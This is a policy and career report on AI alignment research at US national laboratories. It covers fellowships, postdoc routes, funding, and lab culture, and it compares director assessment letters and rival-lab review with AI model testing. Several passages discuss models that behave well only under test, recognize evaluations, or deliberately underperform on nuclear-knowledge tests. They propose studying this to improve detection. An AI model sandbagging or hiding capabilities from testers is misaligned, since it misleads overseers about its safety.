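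Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory comes closest to working on models that behave well only while being tested. Bhavya Kailkhura leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" subject area at its Data Science Institute, and the lab's *Bhavya Kailkhura profile* lists "ML [machine learning] safety and alignment" among his interests. His team develops ways to evaluate and stress-test models and to align them with the lab's scientific and security aims. But the risks he describes in the lab's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery* come from adversaries who attack a system and users who misunderstand it, and neither category covers models that behave well only during testing.

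No lab appears to have published a paper mainly about detecting deception or hidden goals in a language model. Some lab scientists may still work on it, since they often publish as co-authors on university-led papers, and the weapons labs could be doing some of it in secret. But a large program would probably leave traces, such as a named group or a series of conference papers.

The gap probably exists because no sponsor has asked for the work. The labs' missions come from offices in Washington that want warheads, energy and science, and most alignment specialists have gone to companies, universities and nonprofits. The labs have enough equipment, since researchers can do a lot of useful work on deception with open-weight models and a few dozen GPUs, and Frontier has nearly 38,000.

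The Genesis Mission doesn't seem to have changed this. None of the awards the department has publicized is for AI safety as such. Some of the 297 projects may include related work, such as checking when a scientific model's predictions are reliable. That is worth doing, but it addresses errors, such as a wrong temperature from a fusion model, rather than deception. The Office of Science does pay for some AI security research, including SelfGrader, through its AI for Science program.

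### Whether weapons expertise carries over

Supporters can argue that the labs' testing experience makes them the natural center for government work on AI safety. They are clearly right about nuclear dangers. Their case for other AI risks is less obvious but still interesting, because weapons scientists have spent decades on a problem that resembles alignment. They have to vouch for warheads they can't set off, so they rely on simulations, tests of individual parts, careful estimates of uncertainty and reviews by rival labs. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model also has to predict how it will behave in situations that nobody can safely stage.

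The comparison has a serious weakness, though. A model might recognize a test and behave better during it, which a warhead can't do. Weapons scientists also have well-tested equations for what happens inside a bomb, and nobody has anything comparable for a large neural network. Being able to judge whether a bomb would explode gives a designer no special ability to tell whether a model is hiding what it knows. The labs' habits of independent review and of stating how sure they are would be valuable in alignment research, but their methods would mostly not work there.

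That last weakness affects the labs' own specialty. If a model deliberately did badly on a nuclear test, the NNSA's experts would correctly mark its answers as useless but wrongly conclude that it was safe. To trust their results, they need a way to detect when a model is holding back. This is probably the best reason for a weapons lab to start an alignment group, and it applies even if the labs never take a central role. Oak Ridge's tools might help, since a program that searches for jailbreaks could also search for prompts that reveal a model's concealed abilities.

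The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research center under the Commerce Department, arguing that no existing federal institution has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth. The labs have the scale, and they have the technical depth in computing. The complaint about flexibility is fairer, given how long the labs take to buy a computer or clear a new employee. But a new center would have the same legal form as most of the labs and would have to hire its entire staff.

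In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded, published another proposal that leaves out the Energy Department. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to the NSA checking models against its own standard and wants research centers that work for the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to act as outside assessors. Liu favors them because they have secure buildings, skilled staff and existing ties to the agencies involved, and because they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

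The Energy Department's labs have the buildings and staff too, but their funding may be a problem because they are among the main beneficiaries of what companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission. A lab that relies on free credits from Google isn't the ideal judge of Google's next model. Separate teams like those at Idaho National Laboratory could protect each developer's secrets, but they wouldn't stop a lab director from wanting to keep a donor happy. To address that, Congress or the department would have to pay for the testing separately and make sure that no tester's budget depended on a company's gift.

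## Ways into the labs for an alignment researcher

Because the labs do so little alignment research, someone who wants to do it there will usually have to join in another role, such as a doctoral student in computing or a postdoc in machine learning, and then find funding for the alignment work. US citizens can use every route, permanent residents (green card holders) can use many, and other foreign citizens can use only a few.

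### Students

The Office of Science Graduate Student Research program is the easiest way for a doctoral student to try out a lab. It pays PhD candidates to do part of their thesis research with a lab scientist. More than 1,400 students have done so since 2014, and AI is among the eligible fields, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE's Office of Science is now Accepting Applications for Graduate Student Research* (2026). The application requires a letter from the lab scientist, so students have to find a host before applying. Students who know nobody at a lab can write to the program manager, who will suggest names if the thesis fits the office's priorities, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An alignment thesis may have trouble meeting that condition, but one on deception might qualify if it studied, for example, whether an AI agent running chemistry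 experiments reports its results truthfully.

The Computational Science Graduate Fellowship supports students through most of a PhD and requires them to spend at least 12 weeks at a lab. Students already in their second year of graduate school can't apply. People with jobs can apply if they are about to start a doctorate, so it could suit an engineer leaving an AI company. In June, the Department of Energy (2026) chose 29 new fellows, whose subjects include machine learning. Applications for the next class are due on January 7, 2027, according to the Krell Institute, which runs the program.

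Fellows in the NNSA Graduate Fellowship spend a year in the agency's program and site offices, where they brief officials, analyze nuclear security and help prepare for treaty talks, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which runs the program. It is not a research post, but an alignment researcher could learn there how the weapons labs' sponsor decides what to fund. For someone who wants that sponsor to start funding alignment, this may be more useful than another paper.

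In October 2026 the department announced a fellowship for about 100 doctoral students, who will train in both AI and another science and spend time at a lab and at a company. Students can't apply directly, because the awards go to universities, which are competing for five of $20 million each. The deadline is January 12, 2027, and the research must fit the Genesis Mission's challenges, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026). The department plans to provide up to $100 million, but only $20 million is for fiscal 2027 and the rest depends on Congress, according to its *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026).

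| Program | Who may apply | Length | Pay | Citizenship | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate Student Research | PhD candidates | 3 to 12 months | Up to $3,600 a month, plus travel | Citizens and permanent residents | Not normally |
| Computational Science Graduate Fellowship | College seniors, first-year graduate students, people about to start a PhD | Up to 4 years | $45,000 a year, plus tuition | Citizens and permanent residents | Not normally |
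| NNSA Graduate Fellowship | Graduate students and recent graduates (within 18 months) | 1 year | $68,200, or $80,200 with a doctorate | Citizens | Likely, since fellows must be able to get a clearance |
| Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship | Students at the winning universities | 4 years | Not announced | "Domestic" students | Not normally |
| Science Undergraduate Laboratory Internships | Undergraduates | A summer or a semester | Weekly stipend | Citizens and permanent residents | No |

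The lab scientist chooses the project for an undergraduate internship, so an intern can't expect to work on alignment. A student without a green card could look at the fellowships from the Livermore Lab Foundation, a charity that supports the Livermore lab. They are open to anyone living in the United States with the right to work there, according to the foundation's *2026 LLF Fellowship Application FAQ* (2025).

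### New PhDs

An ordinary postdoc works on a project that a staff scientist already has money for. Los Alamos pays at least $97,000 a year and takes people up to five years after they finish the PhD, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Becoming a Postdoc*. Candidates can answer an advertisement or submit a general application, which staff search when they need someone. The lab encourages people to answer advertisements because a scientist is already looking to fill those jobs. An institute at Los Alamos also pays half the cost of postdocs in data science and AI for their first two years.

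The named fellowships are better suited to alignment research because the fellow proposes the topic.

| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Citizenship | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence (Livermore) | Up to 3 years | $151,956 | Most nationalities | None required |
| Oppenheimer (Los Alamos) | 3 years | $123,000 in the first year, as of early 2025 | Most nationalities | Depends on the work |
| Feynman (Los Alamos) | 3 years | Same as Oppenheimer | Usually citizens | Must be able to get a Q clearance |
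| Truman (Sandia) | 3 years | $123,300, or $139,600 in California | Citizens | Must be able to get one |

Applicants for the Lawrence Fellowship write a proposal of up to six pages for a committee drawn from many fields, so an alignment proposal has to make sense to non-specialists such as chemists. The committee reads hundreds of applications, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Fellowship*. It also wants to know why the work should happen at Livermore. The lab's latest advertisement, shared by Wiedinmyer (2026) in *Lawrence Fellowship Postdoctoral Researcher, LLNL*, lists computer science among the eligible fields and requires fellows to work on site full time.

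A member of the technical staff at Los Alamos must nominate and sponsor each candidate for the Oppenheimer and Feynman fellowships, according to the lab's *Eligibility & Appointments*. A candidate therefore needs a contact at the lab well before the December review. The table's nationality rules for these two fellowships come from Northeastern University's fellowship guide.

Sandia takes at most two Truman fellows a year. Besides a salary, each gets up to $100,000 a year for equipment, travel or extra staff, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Truman Fellowship*. That would pay for a lot of alignment research on open-weight models. The lab's Jill Hruby Fellowship pays the same and has the same clearance requirement.

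Two other fellowships are aimed at computing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sidney Fernbach Postdoctoral Fellow* (2025) lists pay of $11,890 to $13,100 a month. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2027 Luis W Alvarez and Grace M Hopper Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists $146,318 to $150,718 a year at a lab that does no classified research.

### Who the labs can't take

Since April 15, 2025, federal law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of the three weapons labs (Ambrose 2024, written shortly before Congress passed the law). The bar does not apply to people who are also US citizens or permanent residents. The energy secretary can make an exception, but few managers would seek one to hire a postdoc, because the secretary must tell Congress at least 30 days beforehand and certify that the visit is in the interest of national security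 (PolicyRisk's summary of the law).

The other 14 labs are outside this law but do their own checks on foreign staff and visitors. Some Republicans want to restrict access to them too. In June 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee complained to Energy Secretary Wright that Chinese nationals had made more than 5,000 visits to the labs in fiscal 2025, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). They have introduced the GATE Act to limit access. In August lawmakers were preparing a ban at all 17 labs that would also cover Cubans, according to RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of an American news report.

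The White House's science and technology strategy that month was friendlier, calling for the US to attract leading foreign talent in fields that matter for national security. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, described this as a departure from the previous year's position. A Chinese researcher considering a three-year post at Berkeley or Argonne would still have to consider that Congress might end it early.

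### Staff jobs

Labs fill many staff scientist jobs with their own postdocs. Most of the AI work they advertise involves using AI in science. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Postdoctoral researcher in fusion energy sciences and AI*, a typical advertisement from 2025, is for someone to build models of fusion plasmas, not to study whether models behave as their developers intend. Among policy jobs, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Center for Global Security Research Postdoctoral Researcher* requires no clearance, while a policy postdoc at Los Alamos required a Q clearance.

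None of these is an alignment job, so an applicant would do better to look for a suitable group than for "alignment" in a job title. The obvious groups are Kailkhura's team at Livermore and the Center for AI Security Research at Oak Ridge, because both do work close enough to alignment that a new colleague could extend it.

Many good alignment researchers can't take a postdoc at the labs because they don't have a doctorate. The labs also need engineers to run supercomputers and write research software, and those jobs often don't require a doctorate. But engineers have less freedom to choose what they work on.

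### Starting alignment work with a lab's own money

Laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD) is the most practical way to start alignment work at a lab that has none. Congress lets each lab spend a small share of its budget on ideas from its own staff, and the average project got about $380,000 in fiscal 2025.

The proposal process differs between labs but usually takes most of a year. The lab announces its subjects of interest, and staff send in short ideas. Those with promising ideas write full proposals, and panels of lab scientists and managers choose among them before the department signs off. A project typically runs for up to three years, with a review each year. New postdocs may have to join a staff member's proposal instead of leading their own.

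A scientist costs a lab far more than a salary once benefits and overhead are added, so $380,000 covers roughly one person's time for a year. That is enough for a small alignment project because the main equipment is already there. For example, a staff scientist and a postdoc could train an open-weight model to hide its knowledge of harmless chemistry, then compare ways of getting the knowledge out. The work would be relevant to a weapons lab because a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of nuclear knowledge could mislead the lab's experts. The first stage would not require a clearance. The ChatGPT biology trial at Los Alamos used the same kind of funding, so AI safety work qualifies.

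By the fourth year the project needs a regular sponsor, such as the NNSA, CAISI or the Pentagon, and without one the team usually goes back to other work. A sensible applicant would talk to possible sponsors in the first year and design an experiment whose result one of them would want.

Scientists who already have a staff or university post can also compete for the Office of Science's early-career awards. In October 2026 the office gave out 67 awards totaling $96 million, or about $1.4 million each, and 19 went to lab scientists, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). The office also announced a "Golden Ticket" pilot that gives reviewers more freedom to back risky ideas. That might help an alignment proposal, which would be unusual for the office, but the work would still have to fit one of its science programs.

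### Working with a lab without joining it

Joint appointments let professors keep their university jobs while a lab pays for part of their time. They are common where a university is close to a lab, as at Berkeley, or at Oak Ridge with the University of Tennessee. They suit established researchers, and the professors' students often get access to the lab.

People with no connection to a lab can get computing time. The yearly competition for time on Frontier and Aurora, called INCITE, accepts proposals from universities, companies and nonprofits, including foreign ones. It favors projects that need a large part of the machine at once, and most alignment experiments don't. The computing centers also give out smaller amounts throughout the year, which would be enough for work on a large open-weight model. Alignment researchers mostly write code for Nvidia chips, and adapting it to Frontier's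 AMD chips or Aurora's Intel ones would probably take some weeks.

A university group can also join a Genesis project. Penn State scientists lead three small projects and are partners in a large one on nuclear plants, led by Idaho National Laboratory. The Department of Energy planned another competition for small and large teams in fiscal 2027, with no restriction on who may apply. Awards will probably be hard to win again, and the money depends on Congress. An alignment researcher would probably do best as the member of a science team who checks whether its AI agents can be trusted.

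Frontier developers also need staff to work with the labs. OpenAI's cleared researchers advise Los Alamos, and Anthropic has offered the department a team of engineers, though Anthropic's standing there is now uncertain. These jobs suit a researcher who wants to keep up with the newest models while learning how a lab works. But the researcher represents the company, and lab staff will consider that when deciding what to share.

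### Federal jobs at headquarters

Staff at the Energy Department's headquarters are civil servants, unlike nearly everyone at the labs. They choose which research to fund, write the calls for proposals and oversee the contractors, but rarely do research themselves. Federal jobs generally require US citizenship, and the maximum salary on the standard federal pay scale is just under $200,000.

One official can affect far more alignment research than one lab scientist can. If the next Genesis call required every team that uses AI agents to test whether those agents misreport results, hundreds of groups would have to think about the problem. The official would need the agreement of several superiors, and a new administration could drop the requirement.

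The department is short of staff, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026) warns that it may not manage the work it has taken on without more and better-targeted hiring. There are therefore useful jobs to fill, although the department's recent staff losses may make it look like an insecure employer. Lab scientists can try working at headquarters without resigning, since labs often lend people to it for a year or two.

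### Two cases

A US citizen who will finish a machine-learning PhD in May 2027 is too late for most of the named fellowships that start that year. Applications for the Lawrence and Truman fellowships were due on October 1, 2026, and those for Berkeley's on October 30. The best option now is to write to scientists at Livermore, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos about an ordinary postdoc and attach a one-page project idea. Los Alamos considers postdoc candidates all year and reviews nominations for most of its fellowships every quarter.

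Someone who starts as an ordinary postdoc can still be considered for a fellowship later. Los Alamos will consider a postdoc for a different appointment within a year of the original hiring date, so someone who started in July 2027 could be a candidate for the Oppenheimer that December. The same person could apply for the Lawrence or the Truman in the autumn.

The choice between the Truman and Lawrence fellowships depends mostly on whether the candidate needs a security clearance, which only an employer can request. The Truman would lead to one, while the Lawrence doesn't require one and pays more. Testing models on nuclear questions requires a clearance, but publishing on deception does not. Candidates for either fellowship should stop using marijuana well before applying. It is legal under state law in California and New Mexico, but the labs follow federal law, and Livermore tests new employees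 for it.

A Canadian with a PhD and several alignment papers but no green card could apply for the Lawrence fellowship, and for the Oppenheimer if a staff member sponsors the application. A computing postdoc at a science lab may be a better choice, because much of a weapons lab would be off limits, including the most interesting nuclear testing. The lab would have to arrange a visa and get approval for site access, so the start date would probably be more than six months away.

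The options depend heavily on citizenship. A citizen of India or Taiwan may face an additional background review at a weapons lab, because the department has had both on its list of sensitive countries. A Chinese citizen without a green card can't realistically work at a weapons lab, and would do better to collaborate from a university or apply for computing time. A green card would remove the nationality bar and open the student programs, but the holder still couldn't get a Q clearance. For any of these people, a frontier developer or a safety nonprofit is probably a better place to do alignment research, at least until they become citizens.

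### Whether to go now

The case for joining a lab now is that a government AI project might start suddenly, and lab directors would turn first to people they already trusted. Getting a clearance takes months, and learning who approves experiments or which computers may hold which data takes longer. Because the labs have so few alignment researchers, someone who arrived in 2027 could influence how a lab tests or guards its first frontier models. By 2029, a new arrival would have to work with rules that other people had written.

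The Manhattan Project is evidence against this. Oppenheimer was a professor when Groves chose him, and most of the leading scientists came straight from universities. A government in a hurry would recruit from the frontier developers and speed up their clearances. An alignment researcher from Anthropic might then arrive at Los Alamos with more authority than one who had been there for three years.

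Which of these is more likely depends on what the project does. If the government wanted to train a frontier model, it would mainly need AI companies' staff, and experience at a national lab would matter little. If it wanted to test or guard models that companies had trained, the labs' existing staff would matter much more. The labs also seem more likely to host testing or guarding work because they are short of chips, so the argument from trust holds up reasonably well.

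The lack of alignment work at the labs is a bigger problem for beginners than for experienced researchers. A new PhD would have no senior alignment researcher to learn from and few colleagues who could spot a bad experiment. One argument for going, that the first alignment researcher at a lab can make more difference than the hundredth at a company, holds only for someone who can already choose a good problem and carry it through alone.

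Lab researchers also work with older or weaker models, especially on classified networks, and normally can't study unreleased systems. Much alignment research needs only open-weight models, but a researcher who wants to know how the newest systems go wrong during training has to be at the company that trains them. Skill with frontier models also goes out of date quickly, so three years away would set a researcher back.

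The labs pay well by academic standards, with a Lawrence fellow earning roughly twice as much as a typical university postdoc. But frontier developers have advertised research jobs at more than twice the Lawrence salary, not counting any shares, and no lab contractor can match that. The gap with developers matters less to someone choosing between a lab and a university.

The government may never start its own frontier AI project, since federal policy has so far left the models with the companies. But the labs' work testing models for nuclear risks is useful either way, and it needs people who understand how models hide what they can do. A clearance is also useful at other agencies.

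A move to a weapons lab makes sense for a US citizen who can run a research project alone and would be glad to have spent three years on government testing even if nothing larger followed. It makes little sense for someone whose only reason to go is to be in position for a national project. That person could keep the possibility open and give up much less by staying at a developer or a nonprofit and writing a paper with a lab scientist.

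## How lab culture differs from defense and intelligence agencies

Scientists at the national labs mostly have more freedom than their counterparts at the CIA or the NSA, above all in what they can publish. The difference is large at a science lab such as Berkeley and much smaller at the weapons labs. Since 1943, when General Groves and Oppenheimer fought over how much the scientists should know, Los Alamos has combined fairly open discussion among colleagues with tight control of communication with outsiders.

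### Groves and Oppenheimer

Groves first planned Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with the scientists as army officers. Oppenheimer was willing, but many of the people he wanted to hire were not. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought a military setting was bad for research, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves gave way for the time being. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* of February 25, 1943, confirmed Oppenheimer as director and promised that the lab would stay civilian through that year. Bacher took the job on the condition that he would resign the day the army took over, which it never did.

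Groves also wanted to keep the scientists apart from one another. Manhattan Project workers learned only what their jobs required, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Oppenheimer thought Los Alamos could not solve its problems that way. By June 1943, his rules gave secret documents to anyone who could work better, or guard secrets more easily, by having them. He set no rules on conversation and started a weekly colloquium on the lab's technical work.

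Groves complained that the Los Alamos colloquium covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules at the other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information. He also strictly controlled contact with the outside world. Censors read the mail from December 1943, and residents could leave the area only in emergencies until the fall of 1944.

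General Leslie Groves had reason to worry about security at Los Alamos. Night patrols there picked up about 30 unsecured documents a week, and two of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were separately passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Tighter compartmentalization might have limited what they could pass on. But both men worked on implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb, so they would have needed to know much of what they leaked to do their jobs.

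Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that Groves saw the scientists as crucial but as only one of many parts of a huge enterprise. That was a fair description of the whole project, which was mostly construction and manufacturing, but less so of Los Alamos. Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, found that people there disagreed daily about whether they worked at an army base, a university or an engineering project. They credit Oppenheimer's personal authority with making the open, collegial version prevail. The scientists' bargaining power must also have helped, since Groves couldn't build a bomb without them. AI researchers would have similar power over the terms of a government project, at least at the beginning.

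### Gusterson at Livermore

The best-known study of how this culture affects people is *Nuclear Rites*, by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson. He had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco until he debated a Livermore scientist at a high school and came away impressed. In 1987, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he moved to Livermore and spent two and a half years studying the lab's staff.

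Gusterson found that the lab attracted people with different political views. Many of the scientists were Christians who were sure their work was moral, and some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, according to the University of California Press' *Nuclear Rites* page. What they had in common came largely from working there. Yee (1998), in a review of *Nuclear Rites*, notes that Gusterson treats getting a Q clearance as a rite of passage. New employees wait months for the clearance, and until it arrives they have no access to the work and colleagues can't discuss it with them. Afterward, they can't discuss much of their working day at home. The shared secrets tie scientists to one another and separate them from other people, including their families.

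Gusterson describes weapons tests as a later stage of the same initiation. Young designers earned the respect of older ones by predicting what a device would do and then seeing it tested in Nevada. Scientists also learned to control their feelings about the work, often through jokes and technical language.

Gusterson's evidence is limited because he studied one lab at the end of the Cold War and, without a clearance, relied on interviews and what he observed outside the lab. But the process he describes could matter for AI safety. A researcher who can discuss a model's dangers only with cleared colleagues has fewer chances to hear that a shared assumption is wrong. Gusterson was himself affected by his time among the scientists, since he came to call their work "important and honorable."

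### Seven points of comparison

The table shows the usual arrangement at each kind of workplace. The Pentagon column includes the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research done elsewhere, and the armed services' own laboratories.

| | Science labs | Weapons labs | Pentagon research offices | NSA and CIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Contractor | Contractor | Federal government | Federal government |
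| Who picks research questions | Department offices, with many proposals from scientists | The NNSA, mainly to meet the needs of the stockpile | Program managers, the armed services and the Pentagon's technology chief | Managers, to meet intelligence needs |
| Publishing | Normal for most work | Normal for open work, after a classification review in sensitive fields | Varies from open to secret | Rare for secret work, with a lifelong duty to submit writing for review |
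| Sharing among colleagues | Open, except for companies' secrets | Open within a project, by clearance and need to know | Varies by program | Strict compartments |
| Careers | Often decades | Often decades | Three to five years for a typical DARPA manager, longer at the service labs | Often decades |
| Rank | A director whom the contractor hires | A director whom the contractor hires | Civilian officials and military officers | A four-star officer at the NSA, a political appointee at the CIA |
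| Formal routes for dissent | Complaints to managers or the department's integrity official | The same, plus reviews by other labs and the directors' yearly letters | Managers, inspectors general and Congress | Inspectors general, congressional committees and dissents in joint estimates |

Career length affects technical judgment. The last US nuclear test was in 1992, so a designer who worked on one has at least 34 years of experience. U.S. Code provisions on the weapons labs require the NNSA to plan for keeping skilled staff and to give each lab "full and complete access to all weapons data." A DARPA manager, by contrast, arrives with recent experience and leaves before their habits become fixed, which might suit a field that changes as fast as AI.

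Authority over research at the Pentagon is divided. Emil Michael, its technology chief, sets technical direction for the whole department, and Defense Secretary Hegseth disbanded several research advisory groups and gave their work to Michael's office. But the Government Accountability Office found that the services' research often didn't match the office's priorities, APS News (2026) reported. The Army, Navy and Air Force objected to submitting their budgets to Michael, saying it would reduce their autonomy and take time. A scientist at a service lab can therefore face conflicting priorities from two sets of superiors. An Energy Department lab scientist may also have several sponsors, but usually only one for each project.

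### Whether lab scientists are freer

The labs' publishing rules support the claim that their culture differs from that of defense and intelligence agencies. The Department of Energy's *DOE Scientific Integrity Policy* (2025) covers contractor employees as well as civil servants. It allows scientists to publish their findings, talk to reporters after notifying management, and give personal opinions on policy if they don't attribute them to the government. Anything in a classified subject area needs a review before release, but the department promises never to use classification to suppress results.

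CIA employees have much less freedom to publish than lab staff. For the rest of their lives, they must submit any writing related to intelligence, including novels, for review before publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former officer, give up his earnings from a book on the fall of Saigon because he had skipped the review, even though the government did not argue that the book contained classified information.

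The weapons labs do not always keep to the department's promise, and a rule against misusing classification is hard to enforce when the evidence is classified. In 2013 James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article that questioned nuclear deterrence. The lab's reviewers had cleared it, but officials then declared that it contained classified information. The lab laid him off the next year, citing budget cuts.

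In August 2026 the Department of Energy issued a new order, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), that bars staff from suppressing findings or dissenting views. But it only requires the integrity official to offer "advice or facilitation," and it does not state that the official can overrule a manager. The order also applies President Trump's 2025 directive on "gold standard science." *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026) argues that this directive has weakened scientists' protections across the government.

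Political pressure can also affect a lab without anyone censoring a paper. *Department of Energy Impacts*, a collection by the American Geophysical Union, includes an anonymous account that the department told scientists, including lab contractors, not to request travel to meetings with "climate" in the name. A single anonymous account is weak evidence, but such an instruction would not clearly break the policy, because it would not alter a finding.

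University researchers with DARPA grants for basic research can usually publish without prior approval. Staff at the Pentagon's contractor-run centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also publish unclassified work, but only after a release review. Computer scientists at Berkeley Lab therefore have more freedom to publish than those at the NSA, while many Pentagon-funded researchers have more than a warhead designer at Livermore.

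The record on dissent is mixed too. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, took his complaints about a surveillance program to the agency's inspector general and to Congress. Prosecutors later charged him under the Espionage Act over documents he had kept, then dropped those charges in 2011 in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanor. But the intelligence agencies have a formal way to record disagreement. The Energy Department's intelligence office, drawing on centrifuge experts at Oak Ridge, used it in the agencies' 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons to reject the CIA's view that Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that the evidence had pointed to ordinary rockets. The president's advisers could read the lab experts' view before the war, but it made little difference.

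### The directors' letters

The weapons labs have a stronger protection for technical judgment. Each year their directors must report on whether every type of warhead their lab is responsible for is still safe and reliable, and the president must receive the reports unaltered. The practice began in the mid-1990s, after the United States stopped test explosions. Several early letters were unclassified and only a few pages long, according to Mason (2021), in *The state of the nuclear stockpile*. The law now requires the reports to be classified. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, sets out the following steps:

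1. By December 1, each director and the commander of US Strategic Command report to their secretary and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. They must say whether an underground test is necessary and, if it is, why nothing else would do.
2. By February 1, the secretaries of energy and defense send the reports to the president "without change." They may attach comments.
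3. By March 15, the president forwards everything to Congress. If that doesn't happen, the directors and the commander brief the congressional defense committees themselves by March 30.

A secretary can dispute a warning from the lab directors but can't edit it, and a president who withholds it can delay its delivery to Congress by only about two weeks. The directors must also report anything that makes it harder for them to judge accurately, such as missing data.

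Each annual assessment letter takes most of a year to prepare. Staff at the Pantex plant in Texas inspect at least one weapon of each type, and engineers test parts under combined spin, shock and vibration, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025). Wallace (2018), in *Developing the Annual Assessment*, written when he directed Los Alamos, explains that nobody can change the specifics once the letter leaves the lab.

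An episode at Livermore in the 1980s shows why a protected route for dissent is useful. Edward Teller, who had helped found the lab, told Reagan administration officials that a space weapon called the X-ray laser was much closer to working than it was. Roy Woodruff, who ran the lab's weapons program, wrote letters to correct him, but the director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send them. Woodruff resigned from the post in 1985.

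The present law would not fully solve Woodruff's problem, because it protects directors from Washington, and Woodruff needed protection from his own director. The letters are also only advisory. In February 2026 an NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that decisions on nuclear testing belong to the president. Directors might hesitate to report bad news, because they work for contractors that need the department to renew their contracts.

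### Review by the rival lab

Partly for that reason, the law requires outsiders to challenge each director's conclusions. Every weapons lab must have a "red team" that includes experts from the other two, and the director's report must summarize the team's findings, so objections can reach the president even if the director would prefer to ignore them.

The NNSA can also go further and set up "dual validation teams." Designers from Livermore, for example, would examine a Los Alamos warhead using all the inspection and test data, make their own calculations and run their own experiments. Wallace heard from both a red team and Livermore's independent assessors before he signed in 2018. The two labs have competed to design warheads for decades, so each has the skill and some motive to find the other's mistakes.

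### Whether these would work for AI

The letters would be easier to adapt to AI than the rival reviews. Congress could require whoever tests frontier models for the government to sign a report on each model, send it to the president unaltered, and brief Congress if the president withheld it. This requirement would have guaranteed that some members of Congress saw the results of the evaluations that CAISI had to stop publishing in June 2026, though it would not have made them public.

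The duty to report obstacles might be the most valuable part. It could require testers to say when a developer has withheld the weights or when the model appears to recognize the tests.

A letter about an AI model would need different timing, since warheads stay in service for decades and developers replace models within months. Finding enough evidence would be harder. Los Alamos bases its letter on an archive of tens of millions of records, including data from past explosions, according to the laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*. The United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests. Nobody has a comparable record linking an AI model's test results to its later behavior, so a signed letter about an AI model would be less informative.

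A lab director vouches for weapons that the lab's own staff designed and understand. Someone signing off on a commercial AI model would be in a different position, because the people who know the model best work for the company that sells it, and a government tester would know much less about how it was made.

Rival review would be difficult among AI companies because they give one another only limited access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in 2025 and published the results, but neither shared its weights or training data. Competing companies also have a commercial reason to exaggerate each other's faults, whereas Livermore gains no customers by criticizing Los Alamos unfairly. Two national labs could review the same model more credibly if both had its weights and knew how the developer had trained it. To get that access, they would need either the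 developer's consent or a law such as the one proposed in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

Another weakness, for warheads as well as AI, is that reviewers who learned from the same data and methods can share blind spots. A second opinion from a similar lab would then add false confidence.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's budget proposals have widened the gap between the two kinds of lab. The fiscal 2026 request would have cut funding for the labs by $2.75 billion and could have cost more than 7,700 jobs, according to Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat quoted in *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs* (Dabbs and Marshall, 2025). Los Alamos and Livermore would have gained money, while the Colorado lab now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies would have taken the largest cut, more than 56 percent.

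The layoffs that followed were smaller than many people had feared. In the summer of 2025, Utility Dive relayed reports that the Colorado lab and Pacific Northwest were each considering up to 1,000 layoffs. The Colorado lab had laid off 114 people that May. It laid off 134 more in February 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *DOE renewable lab slashes 134 jobs*). Brookhaven laid off about 20 people in July 2026, partly because it had closed its main particle collider (MacGowan, 2026, *Brookhaven National Laboratory lays off about 20 workers*). Berkeley's director had told staff a year earlier that cuts were "unavoidable."

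Energy Secretary Wright has loosened the department's supervision of the labs. In March 2025 the department raised the cost above which lab projects need extra oversight. Lab directors welcomed the change, but senior Democrats said it would invite cost overruns. The first phase of the August 2026 rewrite of operating rules revised or canceled about 58 directives, according to Exchange Monitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026).

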